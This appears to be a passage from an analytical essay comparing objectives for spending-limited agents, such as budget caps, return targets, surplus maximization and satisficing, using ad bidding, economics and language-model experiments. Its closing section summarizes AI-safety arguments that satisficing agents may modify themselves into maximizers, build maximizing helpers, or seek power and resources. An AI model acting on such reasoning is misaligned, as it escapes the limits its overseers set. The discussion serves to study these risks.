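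| Budget cap | Value with a floor of 1 | Average return | Value with a set point of 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $2.00 | $100 | $1.00 |
| $225 | $300 | $1.33 | $225 | $1.00 |
| $400 | $400 | $1.00 | $400 | $1.00 |

With the set point, the return no longer falls as the budget grows, but only because the return on the smaller budgets is now as low as on the largest one.

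Advertisers can avoid most of the loss by changing their targets, and Google provided a tool for this in July. They need to monitor the new target, because if competition eases and a campaign could get conversions for $4, a target of $5 may keep the cost near $5. Google suggests that advertisers with a fixed budget who can accept a varying return switch to Maximize conversions or Maximize conversion value. For a campaign that is always limited by its budget, switching should produce something close to the old behaviour.

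The most detailed measurements so far come from Smarter Ecommerce (smec), a company that manages Google Ads for retailers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that smec's median budget-limited campaign had been beating its target return by about 20 percent and was roughly on target within three weeks of the change. A campaign that kept its spending constant would therefore lose about a sixth of its sales value. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week, although a single retailer's prices can jump for other reasons. smec produced these figures itself, from campaigns it has access to. It sells advertising services, and its clients may not be typical.

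Other smec data compare campaigns that were limited by their budgets with campaigns that were not. Schwartz (2026), in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, reported that the median price of a click rose for budget-limited campaigns and diverged from the price other campaigns paid. A seasonal price rise would probably have affected both groups, so the comparison supports the view that Google's change was responsible. But the groups also compete with each other, and Mike Ryan of smec thinks the other campaigns can now buy cheap clicks that budget-limited campaigns used to get. If so, the gap between the groups overstates how much prices rose for the budget-limited ones.

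Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that the average price of a click across its whole advertising business rose 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and the number of paid clicks rose 8 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These figures provide little evidence about the change's effects because they mix affected and unaffected campaigns, and the new behaviour was fully in place only for about the last five weeks of the quarter. The smec data fit Google's description of the change, but how much it cost advertisers as a whole remains uncertain.

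### Ceilings on returns and floors on profit

A set point is partly a ceiling, because it stops the agent from exceeding the target. Economists have studied ceilings on returns since 1962, when Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson published *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*. The paper examined private monopolies, such as telephone companies, whose regulators limited profit to a fair percentage of the capital invested.

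In the running example, let s be a company's capital and V(s) its income after all other costs. An unregulated company that maximizes its surplus invests $100 and takes in $200. Now suppose a regulator limits income to $1.25 per dollar of capital. The company could keep its capital at $100 and cut its prices until income fell to $125, for a surplus of $25. But the limit allows 25 cents of surplus on every dollar of capital, so the company does better by investing more. Its best choice is to invest $256, more than double the unregulated amount. Its income is then $320, exactly $1.25 per dollar of capital, and its surplus is $64.

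Averch and Johnson's own model has two inputs, capital and labour, and the regulator allows a return only on capital. The company therefore uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest method would. They also argued that such a company might expand into another regulated market at a loss, because the extra capital would raise its total allowed profit. This cross-subsidy resembles the one between cheap and expensive clicks, except that the company wants to bring its average return down to the allowed maximum, while the bidding program only has to keep its return above a minimum.

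These results require an allowed return above the cost of capital but below what the company could earn without regulation. They also assume that the regulator enforces the limit constantly. Paul Joskow objected in 1974 that American regulators mostly acted when a company asked to raise its prices. Between reviews, a company could keep what it saved by cutting costs, so it had less reason to waste capital.

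Tests on American electricity companies gave mixed results. Léon Courville (1974), Robert Spann (1974) and H. Craig Petersen (1975) found evidence that the companies used too much capital, but William Boyes (1976) did not. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what the cheapest mix of capital, labour and fuel would have been.

William Baumol's *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) has a closer parallel to the value maximizer. Baumol suggested that managers of large companies try to maximize sales revenue, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. His constraint is a fixed amount of profit, not a ratio. If shareholders in the running example require $75, the manager spends $225, the larger solution of 20√s − s = 75. A profit-maximizing manager would spend $100 and make a profit of $100, so Baumol's manager gives up $25 of profit to increase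 sales.

The model predicts that the two kinds of manager respond differently to a new fixed cost, which could help distinguish them. Suppose the company has to pay a new annual licence fee of $25. A profit maximizer still spends $100, because the fee doesn't change what the next dollar brings in. Baumol's manager now needs a surplus of $100 before the fee, so has to cut spending from $225 to $100.

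Early evidence on Baumol's idea came from executive pay. In 1962, Joseph McGuire, John Chiu and Alvar Elbing found that pay was more closely related to sales than to profits, which would give managers a reason to pursue sales. Wilbur Lewellen and Blaine Huntsman came to the opposite conclusion in 1970, after adjusting for differences between large and small companies. Marshall Hall's 1967 study of company behaviour found little sign that companies with more profit than they needed went on to increase their sales. Baumol's model therefore explains what a sales objective would lead to better than it describes how most companies behave.

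### Making the ratio itself the objective

A principal who wants a good return might tell the agent to maximize the ratio of value to spending, but this has nearly the opposite effect of setting a floor for the ratio. In the running example, the ratio is 20/√s, which keeps rising as spending falls. An agent that spends one cent gets $2 of value, a return of $200 per dollar. No amount above zero is optimal, so the agent spends the smallest amount it can.

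A fixed fee gives the agent a reason to spend more, because it can spread the fee over more value. Suppose the agent must pay $25 to start. It maximizes

20√s/(s + 25)

The ratio peaks where the marginal return equals the average return, with the fee included in the average:

10/√s = 20√s/(s + 25)

Multiplying out gives s + 25 = 2s, so s = 25.

| Objective | Spending after the fee | Value | Total cost | Ratio | Net surplus |
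|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio | $25 | $100 | $50 | 2.0 | $50 |
| Largest surplus | $100 | $200 | $125 | 1.6 | $75 |

The agent that maximizes the ratio turns down purchases that would return almost $2 per dollar spent, because they would lower its average. The agent that maximizes surplus accepts them and ends with $25 more.

The fee also affects the two agents differently. On this curve, the agent that maximizes the ratio always spends an amount equal to the fee. If the fee rises to $64, it spends $64, although its opportunities have not changed. The surplus maximizer spends $100 in both cases. The ratio maximizer spends less than the surplus maximizer whenever the best achievable ratio is above 1, because it stops while the next dollar would still bring in more than a dollar. If the fee is so high that the best ratio is below 1, a ratio maximizer that has to take part will spend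 more than a surplus maximizer would.

### Simulated bidders with different objectives

In an auction, a bidder can also improve its ratio by paying less for the same ad. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) studies how this affects bids and sellers' revenue. Many exchanges for display ads have moved from second-price auctions to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. Auction theory predicts that sellers earn the same from both under standard conditions, including that bidders maximize their surplus.

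Bichler and colleagues compared bidders that maximize payoff, v − p, with bidders that maximize return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the item's value to the bidder and p is the price it pays. A bidder that loses scores zero either way. Suppose an ad in a first-price auction is worth $1 and a bidder lowers its bid from 50 to 40 cents. If it still wins, its payoff rises by a fifth, from 50 to 60 cents, but its return on investment rises by half, from 1 to 1.5. A bidder that maximizes return on investment will therefore accept a higher risk of losing in exchange for a lower price.

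Bichler and colleagues prove that bidders who maximize return on investment bid less than payoff maximizers in first-price auctions, when all bidders are alike and draw their values independently. For example, with three bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and $1, and a minimum bid of 10 cents, the equilibrium bid for an ad worth 90 cents is about 48 cents if the bidders maximize return on investment and 60 cents if they maximize payoff. In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder do best by bidding what the ad is worth to them.

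A proof about equilibrium doesn't guarantee that bidding programs will find it, so Bichler and colleagues also ran simulations with three bidders that learn by trial and error. They tested three learning algorithms:

- **ε-greedy** chooses the bid with the best average result so far, but bids at random 5 percent of the time.
- **Exp3** gives each possible bid a probability and raises the probability of bids that do well.
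- **Thompson sampling** keeps an estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, of how well each bid does. It draws a random value from each estimate and makes the bid with the highest draw.

The bidders competed for ten million rounds, and the researchers recorded the last 50,000. The table shows the seller's average revenue per auction when all three bidders used the same algorithm. Values ranged from 0 to 1.

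| Objective and auction | Computed equilibrium | Learning algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, first-price | 0.496 | 0.495 to 0.509 |
| Payoff, second-price | 0.497 | 0.496 to 0.497 |
| Return on investment, first-price | 0.344 | 0.349 to 0.355 |
| Return on investment, second-price | 0.502 | 0.486 to 0.499 |

The seller's revenue is also what the bidders spend. In the computed equilibrium for first-price auctions, bidders spend 31 percent less when they maximize return on investment than when they maximize payoff. The learning algorithms came close to this figure without using the theory. The number of ads for sale was fixed, so the bidders saved by paying lower prices. An advertiser who maximized the return on a whole campaign could also cut spending by buying fewer ads, as in the running example, but this model scores each ad separately and carries no budget from one auction to the next.

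Bichler and colleagues then considered return on spend, v/p. It is always exactly one more than return on investment, (v − p)/p, but using it as the objective reverses the result. A bidder that wins at a price above the ad's value has a negative return on investment, which is worse than the zero it would score by losing. Its return on spend is still positive, so under that objective winning is better than losing at any price. If bids are capped, it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid the cap, in both first-price and second-price auctions.

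Bichler and colleagues consider this outcome unrealistic because real bidders have budgets, so they added a penalty that grows as the price approaches a limit slightly above the highest possible value. With two bidders subject to this penalty, first-price auctions brought in 6 percent less than second-price auctions, compared with 42 percent less when both bidders maximized return on investment.

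## Maximizing value minus cost

An agent that maximizes net surplus subtracts its spending from the value of the result, so it can have a reason to stop while it still has money left. It chooses s to maximize V(s) − s. One more dollar changes this score by about V′(s) − 1, which is a gain while the marginal return is above $1 and a loss once it falls below. With diminishing returns, the agent therefore stops where

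V′(s) = 1

If s counts units of a resource that cost p dollars each, such as hours of computing time, the agent maximizes V(s) − ps and stops where V′(s) = p.

In the running example, V(s) = 20√s, the marginal return is 10/√s. It falls to $1 when spending reaches $100, so the agent stops there, having produced $200 of value and a surplus of $100. Raising its cap from $225 to $900 doesn't change how much it spends, whereas a value maximizer would spend the extra $675. A cap affects the surplus maximizer only if it is below $100. If the cap were $64, one more dollar of allowance would add about 25 cents of surplus.

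A lower resource price can raise the total bill. Suppose s is hours of computing time and the price drops from $1 to 50 cents an hour. The agent buys 400 hours instead of 100 and pays $200 instead of $100. The surplus also doubles, from $100 to $200, so the extra spending isn't waste.

When a task has a burn-in period, the marginal return still determines where the agent should stop, but the agent should start only if the total surplus at that point is positive. Suppose the first $50 produces nothing, and value is 20√(s − 50) after that, where s is total spending. An agent that quit at the first dollar to return less than a dollar would never begin, but spending $150 would produce $200 of value, a surplus of $50. If the burn-in cost $120 instead, the best stopping point after it would be $220, for only $200 of value, so the agent should not start the task.

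### Elasticity and the right ratio floor

The elasticity of a value curve, ε, is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1 percent:

ε = V′(s) · s/V(s)

Cunningham shows that because V′(s) = 1 at the surplus optimum, spending divided by value equals the elasticity, or ε = s/V(s). In the running example, the elasticity is 0.5, and the agent spends $100 to produce $200 of value.

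The average return at the optimum is therefore 1/ε, which is 2 on this curve, so a ratio floor of 2 gave the largest surplus in the running example. On the curve 32·s^(1/4), which has an elasticity of 0.25, the surplus maximizer spends $16 to produce $64, so the floor would have to be 4. With a floor of 2, a value maximizer would spend about $40 and reduce the surplus from $48 to $40. An advertiser who sets one target for several campaigns with different elasticities will overspend on some and underspend on others.

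Cunningham concludes from this result that if returns to spending on agents diminish faster than returns to spending on people, a company's spending on agents will understate what they contribute. With elasticities of 0.2 for agents and 0.5 for staff, $100 spent on agents would correspond to $500 of value, and $100 spent on staff to $200. The derivation adds the two contributions, so it doesn't account for agents making staff more productive.

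### Counting part of the cost

The hybrid objective, V(s) − λs, ranges from the value maximizer's objective at λ = 0 to the surplus maximizer's at λ = 1. The agent stops spending where V′(s) = λ, which in the running example is at s = 100/λ².

| Weight on cost, λ | Spending | Value | Agent's score | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.8 | $156 | $250 | $125 | $94 |
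| 0.5 | $400 | $400 | $200 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $1,600 | $800 | $400 | −$800 |
| 0 | whole allowance | | | |

At λ = 0.5 the agent counts half of every dollar it spends, but it spends $400, which leaves no surplus. In *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021) study bidders with any λ from 0 to 1 who must also break even overall. On this curve the break-even limit is $400, so every λ from 0 to 0.5 leads to the same spending. Someone who saw only the $400 couldn't tell a pure value maximizer from an agent that counts half its costs.

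A λ above 1 makes sense if the money could earn more elsewhere. At λ = 2, the agent would stop at $25. A principal can also have strategic reasons to choose a λ other than 1 when agents compete.

### The value of further thinking

An agent that reasons before acting has to decide how long to reason. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the economic answer to Matheson and I. J. Good, who in 1968 separately proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the final decision. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea to game-playing programs. The value of a computation is

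expected value of the best action afterwards − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

Suppose an agent must choose between two software fixes. Fix A is worth $50, and fix B is equally likely to be worth $20 or $100. Without testing, the agent picks B, for an expected $60. A test that revealed B's value would let the agent pick A if B is worth $20 and B if it is worth $100, for an average of $75. The test is worth running if it costs less than $15. If A were worth only $10, the agent would pick B whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing even though it would remove just as much uncertainty. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent that always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

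Tuisov also compares agents that have a fixed budget with agents whose objective subtracts a cost for each computation. Before any cost is subtracted, a computation's expected value is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result. An ideal agent with only a budget therefore never gains by stopping early. An ideal agent with a cost per computation stops exactly when no available computation has a positive net value, including the value of later computations it might lead to.

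Those later computations make the rule hard to apply. Russell and Wefald's program judged each step as if it were the last. It soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions, but Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption fails in general. Hay and colleagues explain that the assumption tends to make an agent stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

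For example, suppose option A is worth $60, and option B is worth $100 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and checking one costs $2. If the first condition holds, B is worth an expected $50, which is less than A, so the first check alone can't change the agent's choice. But both conditions hold a quarter of the time, and the agent then gains $40 by switching to B. The expected gain from checking is $10 and the expected cost is $3, since the agent needs the second check only half the time. An agent that looks only one step ahead skips the first check and gives up an expected net gain of $7.

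Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example of the two fixes, perfect information is worth $15, so an agent with only imperfect tests at 50 cents each would run at most 30 on average. It may run more in a single case, because another test can remain worthwhile for as long as the evidence stays balanced, but very long sequences of tests are extremely rare.

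### Language models that weigh gains against costs

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the model's log-probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. The model wrote four chains for each question, and they trained it on those that scored above average. They compared this with training on reasoning that reached the correct answer, whatever its length. With their method, Llama-3.1-8B used 146 tokens per answer and was 63.5 percent accurate, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9 percent for the other method. Only the difference in tokens is larger than the margin of error.

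Some researchers multiply the reward by a discount for each step instead of subtracting a cost. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small controller that decides when a model has reasoned enough to choose its next action. The controller's reward for a successful stop is multiplied by a factor γ at each checkpoint. If γ is 0.95, one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 5 percent of its current level, for example from 60 to 63.2 percent.

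A discount restrains spending less than a price does when success is unlikely. Raising the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles the expected reward, which justifies 13 more checkpoints at γ = 0.95. If the result were worth $1 and the agent had to pay even a tenth of a cent per checkpoint, it would refuse, because the checkpoints would cost 1.3 cents and the extra 1 percent chance is worth only one cent. If the task is hopeless, the discounted reward is zero however long the agent continues, so the discount gives it no reason to stop.

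A model can also receive the costs in its prompt. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could check boxes before choosing, but each check multiplied the prize's value by a known discount factor. If that factor is 0.8, the best policy is to choose a box as soon as its probability of holding the prize exceeds 80 percent, and otherwise to check the most likely box. The model followed the best policy in 23 percent of cases when given only the discount factor, and in 94 percent when also given each box's probability.

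Part of that jump is unsurprising because nobody could find the best policy without the probabilities. But the model also needed to reason through them, since it reached only 20 percent with its reasoning mode off. The benefit was much smaller on factual questions, where the model had to decide whether a document search was worth the reduction in reward. Giving it an estimate of its own chance of being right raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In a third task, training on the discounted reward without such estimates taught the model to always run a test before its code, even when running the code directly carried a relatively small penalty.

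*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stated price makes agents stop when a search tool fails. Models were told that each call cost 0.05, that a correct answer earned 1, and that they could take at most eight actions. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still waited until the deadline to answer, and did no better than when told only the limit. Qwen3-32B responded partly to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, though its success rate was high.

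A mistaken belief that more searching would help doesn't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chances if they answered immediately and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Giving a model a surplus objective therefore doesn't make it maximize surplus. These were small models, however, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop partly from the evidence, without any prompting.

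Extra tool calls can worsen an agent's performance as well as cost money. According to *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a tool call is justified only if its expected utility is positive, yet four of the seven models tested made redundant calls and performed worse. An ideal agent would have ignored the useless results. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes a separate program that sets how many tools an agent gets by weighing the chance that the agent has the tools it needs against their cost. The program worked better when it was trained to predict the payoff from continuing to add tools than when it was trained to predict whether the current tools were enough. This fits the marginal rule, because even an incomplete set of tools isn't worth extending if the next tool adds too little.

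### Constant returns, inflated values and wrong prices

When returns don't diminish, a surplus maximizer will spend everything if each dollar brings in more than a dollar. Suppose every dollar brings in $1.20. Spending s dollars then produces a surplus of 0.2s, so the agent spends $225 under a $225 cap and $900 under a $900 cap. The principal should be pleased, because the surplus rises from $45 to $180. If each dollar brought in 99 cents instead, the agent would spend nothing. An agent that uses its whole allowance may therefore be a surplus maximizer with good opportunities.

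Errors in estimating value are a more serious problem. If the agent believes the result is worth k times its true value, it stops where k·V′(s) = 1. In the running example, it spends 100k² dollars. An agent that overestimates value by a factor of 2 spends $400 and earns no surplus, as if λ were 0.5. If it overestimates by a factor of 3, it spends $900 and loses $300, like a value maximizer with a $900 cap.

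Smaller errors do less damage. An agent that overestimates value by 25 percent spends $156 and still earns a surplus of $94, whereas the value maximizer with a floor of 1 spent $625 and lost $125 with the same error. The effect also depends on the elasticity of the value curve. If value is A·s^α and the agent overestimates it by a factor of k, spending rises by a factor of k^(1/(1−α)). A 10 percent overestimate therefore raises spending by 13 percent when the elasticity α is 0.2, but by 61 percent when it is 0.8. If Cunningham is right that AI agents have low elasticities, such errors should matter less for them.

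Advertisers can be wrong by much more than 25 percent. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports experiments with the ads eBay bought next to search results. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, free results replaced 99.5 percent of the lost clicks. For other searches, the researchers switched off the ads for 60 days in a random 30 percent of eBay's US traffic and found no significant effect on sales. The ads did influence new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers who would have bought anyway.

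A conventional analysis that allowed for time and place estimated a return on investment above 1,400 percent, or more than $15 back for each dollar spent, but the experiment estimated −63 percent, or about 37 cents back. The conventional analysis overstated the amount returned per dollar by a factor of about 40, or about 15 at the favourable end of the experiment's margin of error. A bidding program that used the conventional estimate to maximize surplus would have kept buying ads that lost money. The experiment measured short-term returns for a very well-known company, so lesser-known advertisers may do better.

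Language models misjudge their prospects too, but this can lead them to spend either too much or too little. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that Gemini, after finishing a set of tasks, estimated its success rate at 77 percent when it was 22 percent. An agent that wrongly believes its work is probably correct sees little reason to check it and may stop too early. Overconfidence before a task is more likely to cause overspending, because the agent takes on work it will fail to complete correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models in a scenario where failed attempts were costly and concluded that the models made worse decisions because they judged their own abilities poorly. Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

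The objective can also leave out part of the cost. Suppose each dollar spent on tokens creates checking work that costs a colleague 50 cents in time. The true cost is then $1.50 per dollar spent, so the agent should stop at about $44, for a surplus of $67. An agent that counts only the tokens spends $100, which leaves a surplus of $50 after the cost of checking. Under a flat-rate subscription, the price of extra use is zero, as it was for Pauly's insured patients, so even an agent that maximizes surplus continues until more use stops adding value.

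### Putting a money value on results

The money value that a surplus objective requires can be hard to estimate. A newsletter sign-up may lead to a purchase next year or to nothing. An advertiser who misjudges its value creates the same error as an agent with the wrong k. A budget or a target cost is easier to state, and a budget also makes the bill predictable.

These alternatives still imply a valuation. If the last sale under a budget costs $30, the advertiser is acting as if a sale were worth at least $30. A surplus objective requires the advertiser to state that figure in advance, whereas under a budget it depends on market prices.

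The same problem arises in experiments with language models. De Sabbata and colleagues set their charge per token so that the gains and costs in their formula were of similar size, and Zhang and colleagues simply chose 0.05 per call. Neither charge was based on what an answer was worth to a user. With such a charge, a model might spend the right amount on a student's homework question but far too little on a medical one.

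### Adding a cap to a surplus objective

A surplus maximizer can overestimate value, so a principal might reasonably add a budget cap. The table shows the effect of a $225 cap in the running example. A value maximizer with the same cap always spends the full $225, which leaves a surplus of $75.

| Agent's estimate of value | Spending without a cap | Surplus | Spending with a $225 cap | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
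| A quarter of the true value | $6.25 | $44 | $6.25 | $44 |
| Half the true value | $25 | $75 | $25 | $75 |
| Correct | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Twice the true value | $400 | $0 | $225 | $75 |
| Three times the true value | $900 | −$300 | $225 | $75 |

When an agent has both this objective and a cap, the objective sets spending if the agent's estimate of value is roughly right, and the cap limits the loss if the estimate is far too high. The cap also cuts off the rare long runs that Hay and colleagues describe, but it can't help an agent that underestimates value. In this example, an agent whose estimate is less than half the true value does worse than a value maximizer with the same cap.

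A cap can also block worthwhile spending. If the result really is worth twice as much, so that V(s) = 40√s, the best spend is $400, which yields a surplus of $400. The $225 cap lowers that surplus by only $25, to $375, because the purchases it blocks return little more than they cost. With constant returns of $1.20 per dollar, every blocked purchase returns as much as the first, and a cap of $225 instead of $900 costs the principal $135.

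## Stopping at a good-enough result

A principal who can't put a money value on a result may still know what would be good enough, such as a hotel room under $150 or a program that passes its tests. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this approach, satisficing, in 1955. As Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) explain in *Satisficing*, Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that economic theory assumed. In his model, the agent has an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept, and looks through its options until one meets it. If none does, the agent can lower the level and keep looking. Simon thought it more realistic to have a separate level for each feature. A house buyer might have one for price and another for floor area, and never decide how much extra floor area is worth.

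How well satisficing works depends on what the agent knows. Artinger and colleagues find that it typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows every option and the probability of every outcome. When nobody can list the options or foresee the outcomes, nobody can calculate the best choice, and satisficing can beat more complicated methods.

### Four rules with one name

An instruction to get a good-enough result doesn't tell the agent which adequate result to choose. People use the word "satisficing" for at least four rules:

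- **First adequate option:** examine the options in some order and accept the first that meets the standard.
- **Least cost:** choose the cheapest option that meets the standard.
- **Any adequate option:** choose anything that meets the standard.
- **Highest probability:** make it as likely as possible that the result meets the standard.

Suppose that in the running example, where V(s) = 20√s, the standard is $160 of value and the allowance is $900. Value reaches $160 when √s is 8, so the agent has to spend at least $64.

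| Rule | Spending | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Least cost | $64 | $96 |
| First adequate, trying plans of $25, $50, $75 and so on | $75 | $98 |
| First adequate, starting with the most expensive plan | $900 | −$300 |
| Any adequate option | $64 to $900 | −$300 to $100 |
| Highest probability | $64 to $900 | −$300 to $100 |

The last two rules allow the same spending here because the agent knows the curve, so spending $64 or more is certain to succeed. They allow different spending when success is uncertain.

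Under the least-cost rule, the agent spends (K/20)² to reach a standard of K, so doubling the standard quadruples the spending. A standard of $200 gives the largest surplus, $100, while a standard of $600 uses the whole $900. As with a budget cap, the principal needs some knowledge of the value curve to choose a good standard.

If a task turns out harder or easier than the principal expected, a standard keeps the result the same and the cost changes. Under a cap, the cost stays fixed and the result changes instead. The table compares a surplus maximizer with an agent following the least-cost rule under a $160 standard.

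| Value curve | Least-cost spending | Surplus | Surplus maximizer's spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√s (harder task) | $256 | −$96 | $25 | $25 |
| 20√s | $64 | $96 | $100 | $100 |
| 40√s (easier task) | $16 | $144 | $400 | $400 |

The agent with a standard spends the most where money achieves the least. That is reasonable if the principal must have the result, as with a legally required safety inspection. Otherwise the agent wastes money on hard tasks and misses cheap gains on easy ones. If value levels off at $150, no amount of spending will meet the standard, and an agent that keeps trying will use its whole allowance. The principal therefore has to say what the agent should do when it can't meet the standard, for example lower it, as in Simon's model, or give up after spending a set amount.

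### Choosing the standard

When an agent pays to examine its options, a well-chosen standard can make satisficing as good as maximizing surplus. Suppose an agent pays $1 to examine each supplier's offer, and each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $200. The agent accepts the first offer that meets its standard.

| Standard | Offers examined, on average | Average value accepted | Average surplus |
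|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | $150 | $148 |
| $160 | 5 | $180 | $175 |
| $180 | 10 | $190 | $180 |
| $190 | 20 | $195 | $175 |
| $198 | 100 | $199 | $99 |

The best standard is $180. If an agent already holds an offer worth $180, the next offer has a one-in-ten chance of being better, and a better offer is worth $10 more on average. Another look therefore gains the agent $1 on average, which is exactly what it costs. The agent has to know how the offers vary to work this out, and it often doesn't.

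If the standard is too high, the agent has to find the best option. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out that satisficing and optimizing are the same when the standard lies between the best option and the second best. For example, if three suppliers deliver on time 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, only the first meets a standard of 85 percent. A standard that keeps rising has a similar effect. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It usually sets its standard between the old standard and the best average result so far, but occasionally sets it above anything it has achieved. In the long run, this agent chooses only the options with the highest expected payoff.

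A lower standard can also reduce how much an agent has to learn. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopping agent that would have to go through hundreds or thousands of web pages to be sure of the best deal. The paper's learning algorithm has a setting for how much the agent should learn to get closer to the best behaviour. In simple grid worlds, changing this setting produced agents that settled for different levels of performance. When the best behaviour was within reach, the algorithm could also learn it more efficiently than a similar method that always aimed for the best.

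### When success is uncertain

Suppose an agent has finished work worth $100 if it is correct and nothing otherwise. The work initially has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. Each check costs $1 and halves the remaining chance of error.

| Checks | Chance that the work is correct | Value of the latest check | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | $20.00 |
| 1 | 60% | $40.00 | $59.00 |
| 4 | 95% | $5.00 | $91.00 |
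| 5 | 97.5% | $2.50 | $92.50 |
| 6 | 98.75% | $1.25 | $92.75 |
| 7 | 99.4% | $0.63 | $92.38 |
| 225 | almost 100% | almost nothing | −$125.00 |

Each further check raises the probability of success but never brings it to 100 percent, so an agent that maximizes this probability keeps checking until its allowance is gone. With a $225 allowance, it ends with a net loss of $125. An agent that also counts the cost stops after six checks, because the seventh would cost $1 and add only 63 cents in expected value.

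The principal could instead ask for a minimum probability that the work is correct. The agent needs four checks to be 95 percent sure, seven to be 99 percent sure and ten to be 99.9 percent sure, so even a strict standard takes few checks here. But the agent may be unable to find some errors. If these account for 6 of the 80 percentage points of doubt, the chance that the work is correct never rises above 94 percent, and an agent that must reach 95 percent uses its whole allowance. The agent that weighs the benefit of each check against the resources it uses still stops after six checks.

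In Avilla's demonstration, the instruction to keep researching until confident set a good-enough standard without a number. How much an agent spends under such an instruction depends on how it interprets "confident" and how accurately it judges its own work.

### Objections to satisficing

Some AI safety researchers hoped that satisficing would make powerful AI systems less dangerous, since an agent with a modest goal would have no reason to take extreme measures. Stuart Armstrong challenged this idea in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any expected result that reaches a threshold. If it can modify itself, it can easily reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer, which will do at least as well at the same goal.

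Armstrong then mentioned a reader's example in the post. A game-show contestant wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turned herself into a maximizer, she would refuse the nine to get ten, which would raise her expectation to nine and meet her standard.

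The example works only if her standard is above 8.5 and no higher than 9, the best average she could achieve. With a standard of 8.5 or less, she could stay as she was. Other readers noted that an agent that chose a complete plan in advance could plan to refuse the nine without changing itself. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable step for many satisficers and the only adequate one for some, but it doesn't show that satisficers in general would prefer it.

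Another reader of Armstrong's post thought the more practical danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing helper, which might keep going after the satisficer had what it needed. Ordinary delegation can increase spending in the same way. Suppose an agent that needs a result worth at least $160 passes the job to a second agent and tells it to get the best result that $900 can buy. The second agent gets a result worth $600, which meets the first agent's standard, but the principal pays $900 for it.

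Armstrong's other objection is that satisficing is underdefined. He observes in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that people imagine an agent that does the minimum necessary and disturbs little else, but the usual definition also permits many pathological ways of reaching the goal. The any-adequate rule has this problem, since in the running example it gives the agent no reason to prefer spending $64 to spending $900.

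Alex Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about more outcomes. His satisficer chooses at random among all the outcomes above its threshold. Suppose a robot can go to one place for cherries or to another for either apples or bananas. Averaged over every way of shuffling the values among the three fruits, the robot goes to the second place twice as often as the first, because it offers two outcomes instead of one. Money and computing time also make more outcomes possible, so the agent may be able to reach many adequate outcomes only by first getting more resources.

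Turner's result covers maximizers too, so it gives no reason to prefer them. It holds for most shufflings of a goal, so a particular goal can be an exception. It also applies to an agent that picks an outcome and then works towards it. An agent that picks each action at random will usually not gain much power. In Pac-Man, for example, random moves soon get the player eaten.

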